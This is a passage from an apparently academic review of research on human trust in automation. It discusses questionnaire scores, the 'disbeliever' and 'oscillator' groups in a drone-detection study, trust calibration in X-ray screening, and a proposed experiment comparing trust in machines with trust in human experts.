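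The questionnaire may also predict how closely people watch a machine. The 475 online workers read about situations such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy, and said how often they would check on the automation. Those with higher expectations said they would check less often (a correlation of −.25), and all-or-none thinking made no significant difference. This supports the schema account, in which high expectations make people depend on machines more, but the workers only reported what they would do.

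### People who never trusted the machine

If high expectations make trust brittle, people with high expectations should end up distrusting a machine that often errs. In Chung and Yang's study, participants looked for a person in drone photographs while using a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target. An automated detector was right on only 62% to 70% of the 100 trials. Participants learned after each trial whether the detector had been right, so everyone saw at least 30 mistakes. They also rated their trust in it after each trial.

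The researchers sorted participants by how their trust had changed. For 91 people, trust followed the detector's record much as a simple learning model predicted. Another 25, the "disbelievers", had very low trust throughout, and the trust of 14 "oscillators" swung widely.

The disbelievers had the lowest expectations of automation, averaging 1.55, compared with 1.88 for the largest group and 2.14 for the oscillators. They also scored slightly higher on all-or-none thinking, but the difference was not significant, and a group of 25 is too small to rule out a modest effect. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three groups among 45 people who searched houses with advice from a drone. The disbelievers again had the lowest expectations. This second result matters because Chung and Yang compared the groups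 on 28 personal characteristics, and a few differences would be expected by chance.

The disbelievers seem to have distrusted the detector from the start, rather than losing trust because of its mistakes. In the model fitted to their ratings, their starting trust was roughly 18 out of 100, compared with about 64 for the largest group. The finding is therefore better evidence about who distrusts a machine from the outset than about who abandons one. Still, most people with higher expectations did not become disbelievers, even after seeing more than 30 mistakes. The oscillators could be an exception, since their wide swings in trust might come from overreacting to each error, but there were only 14 of them, and their expectations weren't significantly higher than those of the largest group.

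Low trust also had a disadvantage, even with such a poor detector. Disbelievers checked the photographs themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% in the largest group. This took time away from the joystick task, and their total scores were about 11% lower, but they were not significantly better at detecting people.

### Whether high expectations make trust brittle

The most direct evidence on brittleness comes from luggage screening. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched 200 X-ray images for weapons with an automated aid whose reliability varied. The researchers measured how much each person expected automation to be trustworthy, how much they trusted the aid and how reliable they thought it was. People who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more to changes in the aid's reliability, whether it improved or worsened.

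If trust recovers when an aid improves, that is evidence against brittleness. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, then 70%, then 90% again. A person whose trust is brittle might rate it at 90, then 50, and stay at 50. A person whose trust tracks the aid's accuracy would go from 90 to 70 and back to 90. Both react strongly to the decline, so if the aid only gets worse during an experiment, researchers could easily mistake the second person for the first.

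People can respond more to a change in reliability and still judge it less accurately. When reliability drops from 90% to 70%, someone whose estimate falls from 95% to 40% is more responsive than someone whose estimate falls from 85% to 75%, but much less accurate. The study also measured whether people expected automation to be trustworthy, which is a milder belief than expecting it to be perfect. Its result is evidence that optimists can adjust to a machine's failings, but people who expect perfection might behave differently.

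The difference between optimists and others disappeared when the researchers changed what people believed caused the aid's errors. They concluded that blaming errors on something outside the machine helps people understand when it is reliable. Similarly, in the soldier experiments, students who learned why the detector might err kept more of their trust. These results suggest that how people respond to errors depends partly on what they have been told about them, not just on a fixed trait.

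### Comparing machines with people

The questionnaire has no items about how well people perform. Someone who agrees that automated systems rarely make mistakes may think the same of experienced radiologists, and someone who calls a machine useless after one error may judge colleagues just as harshly. A high score therefore can't show that a person expects more of machines than of human experts, or forgives machines less.

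Carretta and colleagues came closest to making the comparison. They asked three questions about whether automated banking systems, compared with bank employees, perform perfectly, rarely make errors, and are preferable because they minimise errors. The average answer was 3.14 out of 5, only slightly in favour of the machines. Each extra point on the high-expectations scale was associated with an answer 0.64 points higher, while all-or-none thinking made no significant difference. But two of the three questions nearly repeat items from the high-expectations scale with the word "banking" added, so much of this association may come from people giving similar answers to similar questions. The survey also provides little evidence about experts, because a bank employee could be anyone from a trainee cashier to an investment specialist.

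A proper comparison would reword the questionnaire so that participants rate the same statements about automated systems and about human experts. Each participant would then be randomly assigned to work with a machine or a human expert, with both making identical mistakes. If the schema is right, people who are harsher about machines than about experts on the all-or-none items should lose more trust than other participants when they work with the machine, but not when they work with the expert. If people with high all-or-none scores for machines lose trust equally fast in both, the questionnaire has been measuring a general intolerance of mistakes.
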